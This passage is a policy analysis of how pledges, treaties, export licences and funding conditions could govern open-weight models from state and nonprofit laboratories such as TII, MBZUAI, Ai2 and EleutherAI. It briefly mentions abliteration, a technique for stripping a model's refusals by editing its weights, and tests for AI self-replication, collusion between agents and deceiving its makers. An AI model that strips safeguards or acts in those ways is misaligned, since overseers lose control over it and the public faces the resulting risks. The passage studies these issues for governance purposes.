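Two of the 16 original signatories, G42 and TII, are from Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42's shareholders include the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. TII is a research institute with no private investors, but the UK government counted it among "16 AI tech companies" in its press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

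Both accepted the same duties as OpenAI and Google, including the promise not to release a model whose risks they can't reduce enough. They also agreed to follow existing good practices. In AGORA's copy of the text, these include outside red-teaming and incentives for people who find and report flaws.

TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in the same press release that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". TII can keep its promises of openness and safety as long as its models are fairly weak, but it would have to break one of them if a model crossed a risk threshold.

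Under the commitments, each signatory should take advice on risk thresholds, as appropriate, from its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It should also share with that government details that are too sensitive to publish. This adds an outside check on Google, because the American government doesn't own Google and may want different things. It adds little for TII, because TII's home government includes its owner.

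Under another clause, which suits a state laboratory better, a developer's thresholds should match any relevant international agreement that its home government has joined. If the UAE accepted a treaty limit on AI help with biological weapons, for example, TII would already have promised to adopt it.

### G42 published a framework and TII did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which developers have published a framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII with five companies that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also by METR and updated in December 2025, names 12 developers with frameworks, not including TII. Nothing suggests that TII has published one since. In Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, Ray O Johnson, speaking as TII's chief executive, describes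 Abu Dhabi's research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design", but the article mentions no document with thresholds or a rule for withholding a model.

Many other companies broke the same promise. Eight of the 20 organisations that had signed by 2025 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories. None scored above a B-minus and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

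TII's best defence is that the commitments cover only frontier models, which it doesn't make. Eight days before the Seoul summit, it released Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter model that was far from the frontier. Its main release of October 2026 was a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

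This defence is reasonable for the duty to test models, but weaker for the duty to publish a framework. G42 and the Korean company Naver were also well behind the frontier, and both published one. METR offers a template for developers of "pre-frontier" AI. TII could have kept the promise with almost no effort by publishing a short document stating that its models pose little risk and at what point that would change.

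G42 worked with METR and the French nonprofit SaferAI on its framework. In its summary, G42 names two dangerous capabilities, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and lists autonomous operation and manipulation as possible additions. It defines four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. It mentions a possible open-source release only at the lowest security level, for models with "no significant security risks". Models at the second level need access controls, which nobody can apply to published weights. G42 therefore has a written rule about when not to publish, which the safety reports for Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon lack.

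G42's own executives lead the board that enforces its framework, Finance Middle East reported, although the company also promised annual external reviews and public transparency reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks, including G42's, on 65 criteria and gave them low marks overall. It found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Stelling and several of her co-authors work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, so the organisation was assessing its own work as well as the frameworks of G42's competitors.

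TII and G42 make an unusually close comparison because they signed the same pledge on the same day and answer to the same ruling family. But G42 has an American investor, business customers and a constant need for American export licences, while TII has much less of all three. The difference fits the idea that commercial pressure makes developers keep their pledges, although two cases can't prove it. G42 may simply have had more staff to write policies.

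### Does anything bind MBZUAI?

MBZUAI publishes the strongest general models of any noncommercial developer, but it did not sign the Seoul commitments and is not on METR's list of later signatories. None of the published pledges binds it. The EU's copyright and data-summary rules probably apply to K2 Horizon, but they do not address dangerous capabilities.

G42's pledge might cover some of MBZUAI's work. The two jointly launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in September 2025. If G42 counts a joint release as its own, its framework should apply to that model. It is unclear from the summary whether G42 does, and MBZUAI could avoid the question by releasing its next model alone. A pledge applies only to the organization that signed it, so a government with several laboratories can have one honor a pledge while another releases models outside it.

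Abu Dhabi has also created the Falcon Foundation, a nonprofit set up to release generative models, beginning with Falcon. The foundation did not sign at Seoul either.

### From the UAE's signature to the laboratory

Suppose the UAE promised other governments that it would test powerful models before publication. The promise would have to pass through four bodies to affect the next Falcon:

1. The federal government signs, because the UAE's constitution makes foreign policy a federal matter.
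2. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the emirate, adopts the promise as policy.
3. The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which answers to the Executive Council, turns it into conditions for research.
4. TII, which is part of ATRC, changes what it tests and publishes.

Abu Dhabi created ATRC by law in 2020. ATRC sets the emirate's research priorities and the standards for approving, financing and carrying out research contracts, subject to the Executive Council's approval, according to ASPIRE's *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law establishing Advanced Technology Research*. The Executive Council's chairman appoints ATRC's board. According to ATRC, the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chairs both the Executive Council and ATRC's board. In Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon Team*, TII's researchers describe the institute as part of ATRC, so the crown prince could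 probably make TII hold back a model if he wanted to.

The law could also apply to MBZUAI, because it gives ATRC oversight of all research and development in the emirate, explicitly including noncommercial academic work. A higher body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, is responsible for policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The president created it in 2024, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Its current members include Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, Peng Xiao, who runs G42, and Sultan Al Jaber, the founding chairman of MBZUAI's trustees, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and G42. The council could set a single release policy for all three developers.

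The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns the laboratories, but only the UAE's federal government signs treaties. This division matters little in practice, because Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the UAE's president, and the usual rules of state responsibility treat the acts of a regional government as acts of the state.

A more serious problem is that the same few people would make the promise, carry it out and judge whether they had kept it. No opposition party or independent regulator is likely to complain if they break it. It is also unclear whether the UAE thinks it has promised anything about its own releases. The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) supports international rules that hold nations accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". An institute that publishes a model in good faith intends no harm, even if someone else misuses it. The same document presents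 TII's open release of Falcon as a contribution to the world.

Switzerland has nearly the opposite problem. Its constitution protects freedom of research, and the two universities behind Apertus run their own affairs under broad goals set by the federal government, so a minister couldn't simply order EPFL to cancel a release. A binding Swiss promise would probably need a law or a change in those goals. That would take longer, but parliament, the press and university staff would notice if the government ignored the promise.

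### What the three governments have signed

The table covers the main declarations from the AI summits, the Paris Call and the one treaty on AI that Switzerland has signed.

| Text | UAE | Switzerland | China | What it means for a state's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Frontier developers should test for safety, with no rule on release |
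| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Governments will work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | No duty to test or withhold a model |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Did not sign | Signed in 2025 | Did not sign | Covers public authorities but exempts most research before release |
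| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary, with an emphasis on wide access |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Duties for developers, with governments as policy makers |

China was absent at Seoul partly because, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains, the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration but signed the next summit's statement in Paris. The Paris statement required much less of China. The Seoul ministers had at least agreed to work on thresholds. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British hosts called this "an important first step" towards global standards.

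The Council of Europe convention comes closest to covering a state's own models. It is a treaty that explicitly applies to public authorities, and its research exemption ends when a system becomes available for use. But it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms and contains no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities. It binds Switzerland only once the country ratifies it, and the Swiss government planned to put the necessary legislation out for consultation by the end of 2026.

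Older weapons treaties may matter more. All three states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to help others acquire such weapons, and a 2004 Security Council resolution forbids support for non-state groups seeking them. A government that published a model knowing it could guide someone through making a pathogen would find it hard to argue that it had complied. But both texts were written to prevent deliberate assistance, and lawyers could dispute whether putting a general-purpose model online counts. The convention also has no inspectors.

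### The Paris Call and the UN

Lists of who signed the Paris Call differ. Stanciuc named six countries and ten companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported that the Call is still open to new signatories, so timing may explain some of the difference. Both lists include Bahrain, the UAE's neighbour, but neither includes the UAE, Switzerland or China.

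Nonprofits can sign too. The first signatories included SaferAI and LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, but not Ai2, EleutherAI or the institutions behind Apertus.

The Dutch text limits the promise of a shutdown mechanism to operations within developers' "control", so the developer of an open model doesn't have to switch off copies on other people's computers. The text also has a clause on *abliteration*, a technique for removing a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. Developers acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but they don't promise any specific action.

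The bigger gap is that a government could end up supervising its own developer. Signatories promise to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This makes sense when the French government oversees Mistral, but if the UAE joined, Abu Dhabi's officials could end up approving Abu Dhabi's own models. The Call also includes a request for independent third-party evaluation, which could solve this problem if the evaluator came from another country. For shared methods, it refers to an international network of government testing bodies, but none of the three states was among that network's ten founding members.

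United Nations efforts are wider in scope but involve weaker promises. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China, Switzerland and the UAE can all take part. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). On the same day, Finland's president published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The UN Security Council discussed the subject two days later. At that meeting, Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's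 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to assess and verify what frontier models can do.

Governments would readily sign a ban on use, but it would leave a state institute free to publish a model that makes the forbidden use easier. The verification part of Amodei's proposal would do more to control release, though only if inspectors could test a state's own models before publication. The Security Council could impose such a rule on every country, but China and the United States could each veto it.

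### Two Chinese state laboratories

China's best-known open models come from private companies, but city governments also back large laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Intern family, including Intern-S1, a 241-billion-parameter model for scientific work released in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publishes models for text, images and search. Neither laboratory signed the Seoul commitments, whose Chinese signatories are all companies. Zhipu signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined afterwards, but none of the three had published a framework by late 2025.

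In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before anyone deploys it. "Red lines" mark intolerable risks, at which development or deployment should stop until the developer has reduced the danger.

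The laboratory then tested a range of models, including foreign ones, in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, but several crossed yellow lines, particularly for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that many models offered worrying help with biology and chemistry. These results are far out of date for the models of late 2026, but they are still more than TII has published about severe risks in its own models.

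The framework is guidance for developers in general, which is weaker than a promise by the laboratory to withhold its next Intern model. Shanghai's officials could order the laboratory to withhold the model, but no published agreement obliges them to.

BAAI has contributed to safety mostly by bringing people together. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power, help make weapons, launch cyberattacks or deceive their makers. The participants signed as individuals, so BAAI took on no obligations. It doesn't appear to have a framework like Shanghai's.

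TII signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing, while Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework without signing. This contrast is a reason not to put much faith in pledges. Personal contacts may explain more than signatures do. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, publicly welcomed the Seoul commitments the day they were announced, and his organisation co-wrote the Shanghai framework the following year. He has since worked on a framework for open-weight models with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A laboratory can, with little sacrifice, gain some international standing by publishing careful safety work.

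### American chips as leverage

Abu Dhabi needs the most advanced AI chips, and American law requires a licence to export them to the UAE. In theory, the licence could include conditions on what the chips' owner does with its models.

The US government has already used this leverage on another issue, G42's links with China. American officials were worried about those links before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024. The company sold its holdings in Chinese firms and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. G42 is close to the UAE's rulers, and it made these changes under foreign pressure, although it received $1.5 billion and access to American technology in return.

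The two governments agreed on a much larger exchange when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its published terms fall under a few headings:

- **Computing.** G42 would build a data-centre campus with five gigawatts of power, where American companies would run much of the capacity. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.
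- **Investment.** The UAE would finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.
- **Security and diversion.** The UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and prevent anyone from passing the chips to third countries, above all China.

Licences followed slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI.

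None of the published terms restricts the release of a model trained on the chips. They cover where the hardware is, who can use it and where the money goes. The licences are not public and might contain a condition on model weights, but neither government has mentioned one.

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

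American officials could still add a release condition to future licences, such as an outside test before anyone publishes a model trained on the chips with more than a set amount of computing. G42 already has to report on its use of the hardware, so this would extend an existing duty. But the Trump administration may not want such a condition. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. Having promoted open weights at home, the administration would have trouble explaining why Abu Dhabi should withhold its own.

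The leverage also weakens with every shipment, because Washington can threaten to stop the next delivery, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 35,000 chips could repeat the main training run of K2 Horizon's flagship in about two days and reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, in under three months. GB300 chips are considerably faster.

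Switzerland is exposed to the same pressure. The diffusion rule left it out of the group of 18 close allies with nearly free access to chips, which caused some alarm there. The United States has little left to threaten BAAI with, because it already put the academy on its trade blacklist in March 2025. It can now use that penalty as leverage only by offering to lift it.

### Are states easier to bind than nonprofits?

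The reasons for starting with states are mainly practical. One agreement with the UAE could cover TII, MBZUAI and G42, while a negotiator would have to approach Ai2, EleutherAI and every future volunteer group separately. A state also has interests outside AI, such as trade and security, that others can use in a bargain. States are easy to find and unlikely to dissolve, while the next volunteer group might form as EleutherAI did, among strangers on a chat server, and have no address where a negotiator could reach it.

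States want things a nonprofit doesn't. ATRC's description of itself for the STS forum, a science conference, includes the phrase "capability is sovereignty". Computer Weekly presents Falcon as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. A country with that aim would not be fully satisfied with access to a better American model, because the Americans could withdraw it. It might accept a delay in publishing weights more readily than a nonprofit would, since it could still use the model itself, and sovereignty is a much weaker reason to release a model than to build one.

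Prestige is the stronger reason to publish. The headline of Combs (2026), *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, presents K2 Horizon's launch as a record, and a record loses its value if another developer sets it first. But prestige can come from other things. Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and having no published rule for its own Apertus models would embarrass the host. The UAE could receive a similar role, perhaps a seat in the network of testing bodies, in exchange for letting that network test K2 models before release.

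The hardest objection to answer is that states would be policing themselves. A nonprofit that ignores a pledge may have to explain itself to a donor, a journalist or a former employee, but when a state laboratory does so, the people who could correct it are often those who approved the release. Fully open releases help a little because outsiders can check the training data and repeat the tests, though only after publication. An agreement would need a foreign or international tester with access to the weights before release, which governments are reluctant to grant even for models they don't own.

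The effect of an agreement also depends heavily on which state signs it. In the twelve-month example, binding only the noncommercial developers achieved nothing, because commercial open-weight developers published first. A deal with the UAE alone would have the same result. China is different because its government has authority over Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as well as the laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing. An agreement that the Chinese government enforced could delay most of the leading open-weight models, and only then would a promise from the UAE or Switzerland add months to the delay. China has so far encouraged open models as part of its diplomacy, and it would want something substantial in return, most obviously chips.

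## Who pays for noncommercial models and what conditions funders set

A state can give orders to a laboratory it owns, while Ai2, EleutherAI and the universities behind Apertus depend on donors, grant agencies and whoever lends them computers. Any of these funders could attach conditions to their support. In their published terms, they mostly ask recipients to share their results, and some ask for open models. None of the terms described below requires a test for dangerous capabilities before release.

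### Ai2's money

Paul Allen first funded Ai2 through his company Vulcan, and his estate took over after he died in 2018. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts his endowment of the institute at $125 million. Ai2 now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to set up and that launched publicly in August 2025.

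That same month, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years, the largest award to a noncommercial developer in America so far. NSF, a federal research funder, is giving $75 million. Nvidia's $77 million includes its HGX B300 systems, according to Wells in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. The project, OMAI, is meant to produce fully open models for scientists. Ai2 switched on the new cluster, near Austin, on 7 May 2026.

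GeekWire reported that most of the money will go to computing. At the prices used earlier, one training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, costs $140 million to $210 million, so five years of this funding would barely pay for one. Any requirement that Ai2 run safety tests in this period will probably come from a funder rather than a state.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes the economic case for sharing everything. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, and other laboratories needn't repeat that work if Ai2 publishes what it learned. The same figure roughly measures how much effort a published recipe saves anyone who copies the model, including people NSF would not choose to help.

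Ai2's future remained unsettled after the award. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, left in March 2026 to work on large-scale frontier AI. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. He said Ai2 would continue with Olmo and that its 2026 programmes were fully funded.

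According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, people with knowledge of the situation said that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual support with a process in which Ai2 submits proposals. They expected the new process to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

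Farhadi went to Microsoft, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and two other senior figures. A funder can therefore slow open development by paying for something else, even if it sets no conditions. The researchers are still building models, but at a company that has signed safety pledges and has far more computing power.

The fund's new direction may matter more for biology than for chatbots. The fund also supports a programme in which the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience organisation, will build open AI models for biological design with the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center (Allen Institute, *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*). Olmo trails the frontier by more than a year, but nonprofits can lead in biological models. The same foundation pays for both Olmo and the biological models, and it has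 much more reason to ask for tests of the latter.

Some gifts need no safety conditions. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 plans to release the training code. A safety review of a climate model would waste time, so funders' conditions should depend on what the model can do.

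### What NSF asks of Ai2

NSF made the award through a programme whose rules cover research infrastructure of every kind. *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023) requires applicants to say whether a project is likely to affect the environment or historic sites. Recipients must use iron and steel from the United States unless NSF grants a waiver, and must credit NSF in media interviews. Reviewers examine an applicant's risk management plan when they assess the project's cost, schedule and management, but the review criteria and award conditions don't mention dangerous AI capabilities.

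NSF programme officers can add terms to individual awards, so Ai2's agreement might contain a safety condition that isn't in the general rules. Nothing in NSF's public statements suggests that it does. NSF announced the project as a way to ensure that the United States produces "the leading open models".

Ai2's NSF award comes close to obliging it to release its models openly. An NSF award incorporates the recipient's proposal, and the project summary reproduced by HigherGov promises a series of open models, with an emphasis on transparency and open data. If Ai2 trained a model and then withheld it as too dangerous, it would be failing to deliver what NSF paid for. Federal grant rules let a recipient ask permission to change a project's scope, and NSF might well agree, but Ai2 would need that permission only to withhold the model, not to release it.

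NSF can enforce a condition because it pays in instalments. AI Analytics' *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, a copy of the award record from June 2026, shows that NSF had committed $18.1 million of an estimated $75 million. NSF can make site visits and periodic reviews, and it delays later payments if an annual report is missing. This influence ends in July 2030 because the programme doesn't renew its awards.

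Federal agencies can also cancel grants. NSF ended more than a thousand in the spring of 2025, saying they no longer fitted its priorities. Many concerned diversity or misinformation. That August, a presidential order told agencies to write broader termination rights into new awards. Researchers therefore have good reason to distrust any clause that lets a government control publication, even one about biological weapons. A safety condition would have to name the dangers it covers and leave the judgement to people outside the agency's political leadership.

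### EleutherAI's donors and borrowed chips

EleutherAI's annual budget was far smaller, at under $3 million in early 2025. It received grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also lists the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda among the funders when EleutherAI became a nonprofit. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

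Money gives funders only limited influence over a group like EleutherAI. Stella Biderman, who runs it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million for the group if it gave up its nonprofit status. She refused, although the sum was more than 30 times the group's budget. EleutherAI would probably also refuse a donor who demanded that it stop publishing. It might welcome a demand for safety tests, since it already develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning and runs a programme with the research group FAR.AI on safer pretraining for open-weight models.

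Much of EleutherAI's early support came as computing. Google lent the chips for GPT-J through its TPU Research Cloud, whose terms ask users to share their results publicly, give Google feedback and follow Google's AI Principles. The last term is the closest to a safety condition in any of these arrangements, but the principles are broad and Google doesn't ask to see test results before a user publishes a model. CoreWeave lent the 96 chips for GPT-NeoX. Lending chips gives a funder a practical advantage over giving a grant, because the funder can stop a training run halfway.

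Small grants can pay for useful safety work at this scale. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). By the earlier estimate, testing whether someone can train dangerous knowledge back into a model like Olmo 3 costs under $1,000 in chip time. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which EleutherAI co-hosts, as part of an effort to make different developers' test results comparable. However, developers can ignore these offers.

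### Public supercomputers

Governments provide computing time on terms they wrote for physicists and climate scientists, who rarely produce anything others could misuse. France's Jean Zay supercomputer is free for open research, on condition that users publish their results. BigScience trained BLOOM there in 2022, using 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months. BigScience itself added the restrictions on harmful uses in BLOOM's licence.

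Switzerland's case is simpler because the developer and the funder are nearly the same. The ETH Board, which oversees both federal universities, funds the Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028, and ETH Zurich runs the centre that operates the Alps supercomputer. Nobody outside the federal university system has to approve an Apertus release. If Switzerland wanted a release rule, it could easily attach one to the allocation of time on Alps, since the project has no other machine of that size.

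The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has the most useful wording for a funder that wants openness without forcing a dangerous release. In a 2024 competition, it gave four small companies €1 million and 8 million hours of computing to share. It expected the winners either to release their models under an open-source licence for noncommercial use or to publish their research findings. A winner that judged its model too dangerous to release could therefore publish a paper instead. The EU probably included this alternative to protect trade secrets, but other funders could adopt it unchanged for safety reasons.

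Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires applicants to say whether their results could be misused, and officials can respond by restricting who sees those results. But applicants answer before the work starts, when nobody knows what a model will be able to do.

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives researchers free time on the department's largest machines if they publish their results. EleutherAI and several partners used it in 2023 to train open models on the Summit supercomputer. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a national AI research resource since January 2024. Its first call favoured projects on safe and trustworthy AI, which influenced what people studied but set no rule for releasing models. Biderman has asked the US government for more computing for open research, and the government could attach a release rule to each new allocation.

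California could set conditions for users of CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster, before it is built. SB 53 requires a 14-member consortium to deliver a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four members from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from public-interest groups and four technical experts. The consortium depends on funding from the legislature, though the University of California may accept private donations to build the cluster. Under the law, CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law doesn't specify what its users must do. The consortium could propose a testing rule for large training runs, which would cover noncommercial developers that the rest of SB 53 leaves out.

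| Source of money or computing | Recipient | Terms on openness | Terms on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Ai2 | The award incorporates a proposal for open models | None in the general rules |
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | EleutherAI (GPT-J) | Share results publicly | Follow Google's AI Principles |
| Jean Zay | BigScience | Publish results | Not known |
| EuroHPC's 2024 competition | Four companies | Open licence or published findings | Not known |
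| INCITE | EleutherAI and partners | Publish results | Not known |
| CalCompute | None yet | Not written | Not written |

Nvidia's agreement with Ai2 and the private foundations' grant letters are missing from the table because their terms are not public.

### How a condition could work

Ai2 expected the first major OMAI model about 18 months into the project, which means early 2027. NSF and Ai2 could still agree on a condition before then:

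1. Before the main training run, Ai2 describes how it will filter the data, which tests it will run and what result would stop a release. NSF then pays for the computing.
2. When training ends, Ai2 tests the model before and after trying to remove its safeguards. A government testing centre such as CAISI repeats the most sensitive tests on the unreleased weights.
3. A small panel has 30 days to approve the release, ask for changes or put it on hold. It looks at the late checkpoints and the recipe as well as the final model.
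4. NSF makes the last payment once the tests and the review are finished, whatever the panel decides.
5. The panel reconsiders a hold every three months and lifts it if people can already download an equally capable model.

Funders are most likely to get the fourth step wrong. If they pay Ai2 only for a released model, Ai2 loses money by being careful, and its staff will know this when they choose the tests.

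Ai2's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* mentions that OMAI already has scientific and technical advisory boards. These boards shouldn't act as the panel, because a developer shouldn't choose its own reviewers. As the example with 20 developers showed, an assigned reviewer is a much stronger check than one the developer finds itself.

Withheld payments should deter a nonprofit better than liability does. The small nonprofit in the earlier example faced an expected liability loss of at most $200,000. On the June 2026 figures, NSF had yet to commit $56.9 million to Ai2. If NSF held back a tenth of that, Ai2 would risk losing $5.7 million, nearly 30 times as much, and NSF would almost certainly notice a public release that the panel had not approved. Safety work for a model like Olmo 3 would cost an estimated $210,000, about 0.14% of the $152 million.

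Under the fifth step, the panel would approve nearly everything while stronger commercial models stay online. Ai2 would still have the tests and the panel in place if the companies behind those models later held back their models.

### What biology's funders learned

American agencies have tried most of this on research with dangerous viruses. In October 2014 the government paused funding for about 20 projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review. Agencies had to send the department any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and a panel advised on whether to fund it.

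Few projects reached the panel, and the department reviewed only three in the first five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticised the department for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. A rule that asks NSF officials to refer "dangerous" AI models would probably produce similarly few referrals. A test score is a better trigger because nobody has to accuse a colleague of doing dangerous work.

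A numerical trigger isn't enough by itself, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found with EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that paid for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan. NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times better than the original. In August 2021, EcoHealth submitted a progress report, nearly two years late, describing mice that became sicker with a modified virus than with the original. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately, but EcoHealth disputed that it met the trigger. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, more than three years after receiving the report.

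NIH wrote a sensible condition but relied on the recipient to say when it applied. An AI funder could avoid this by having outsiders run the tests. It could also treat a late report as a reason to stop the work, whereas NSF's current rule only delays funding.

Funding conditions also leave gaps because they may not cover work the funder didn't directly pay for. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains without asking NIH first. The university said it didn't need to ask because NIH had not directly funded the experiment, although NIH grants had helped pay for the team's tools. Similarly, if Ai2 trained one model with NSF money and the next with a private gift, NSF's conditions might not cover the second. A 2014 US policy on misuse of biological research addressed this problem by covering institutions that took any federal life-science funding, even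 when someone else paid for the experiment.

These rules are now unsettled. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy, a deadline it missed. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, some on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that they couldn't tell what the order covered.

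For synthetic DNA, the funding condition instead applies to what researchers buy. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded scientists were to order DNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. Even suppliers that had never taken a grant would have to screen to sell to them. Trump's order also called for this framework to be revised by August 2025, but that deadline also passed without a new version. Agencies put the requirement on hold in the meantime.

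The framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they screened orders, even though there was already evidence that screening often failed. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for enforcement instead of voluntary statements. It also encouraged open-weight AI models but attached no comparable condition to public funding for them.

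An AI version of the DNA rule could require grant recipients to build only on models whose developers have published safety tests. This would affect training methods like MBZUAI's, which rely on text generated by companies' models. It would put less pressure on those companies than the DNA rule puts on DNA suppliers, because researchers download the models for free and the companies would lose no sales.

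### Where funders have little influence

The American government funds open models partly to compete with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that the Ai2 award "puts the Action Plan to work". The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". An agency following that plan will hesitate to pay for a panel that can delay an American model's release while Alibaba's models stay online. The government has since changed its attitude to testing and given frontier developers until December 2026 to hire auditors, but that deadline doesn't apply to Ai2.

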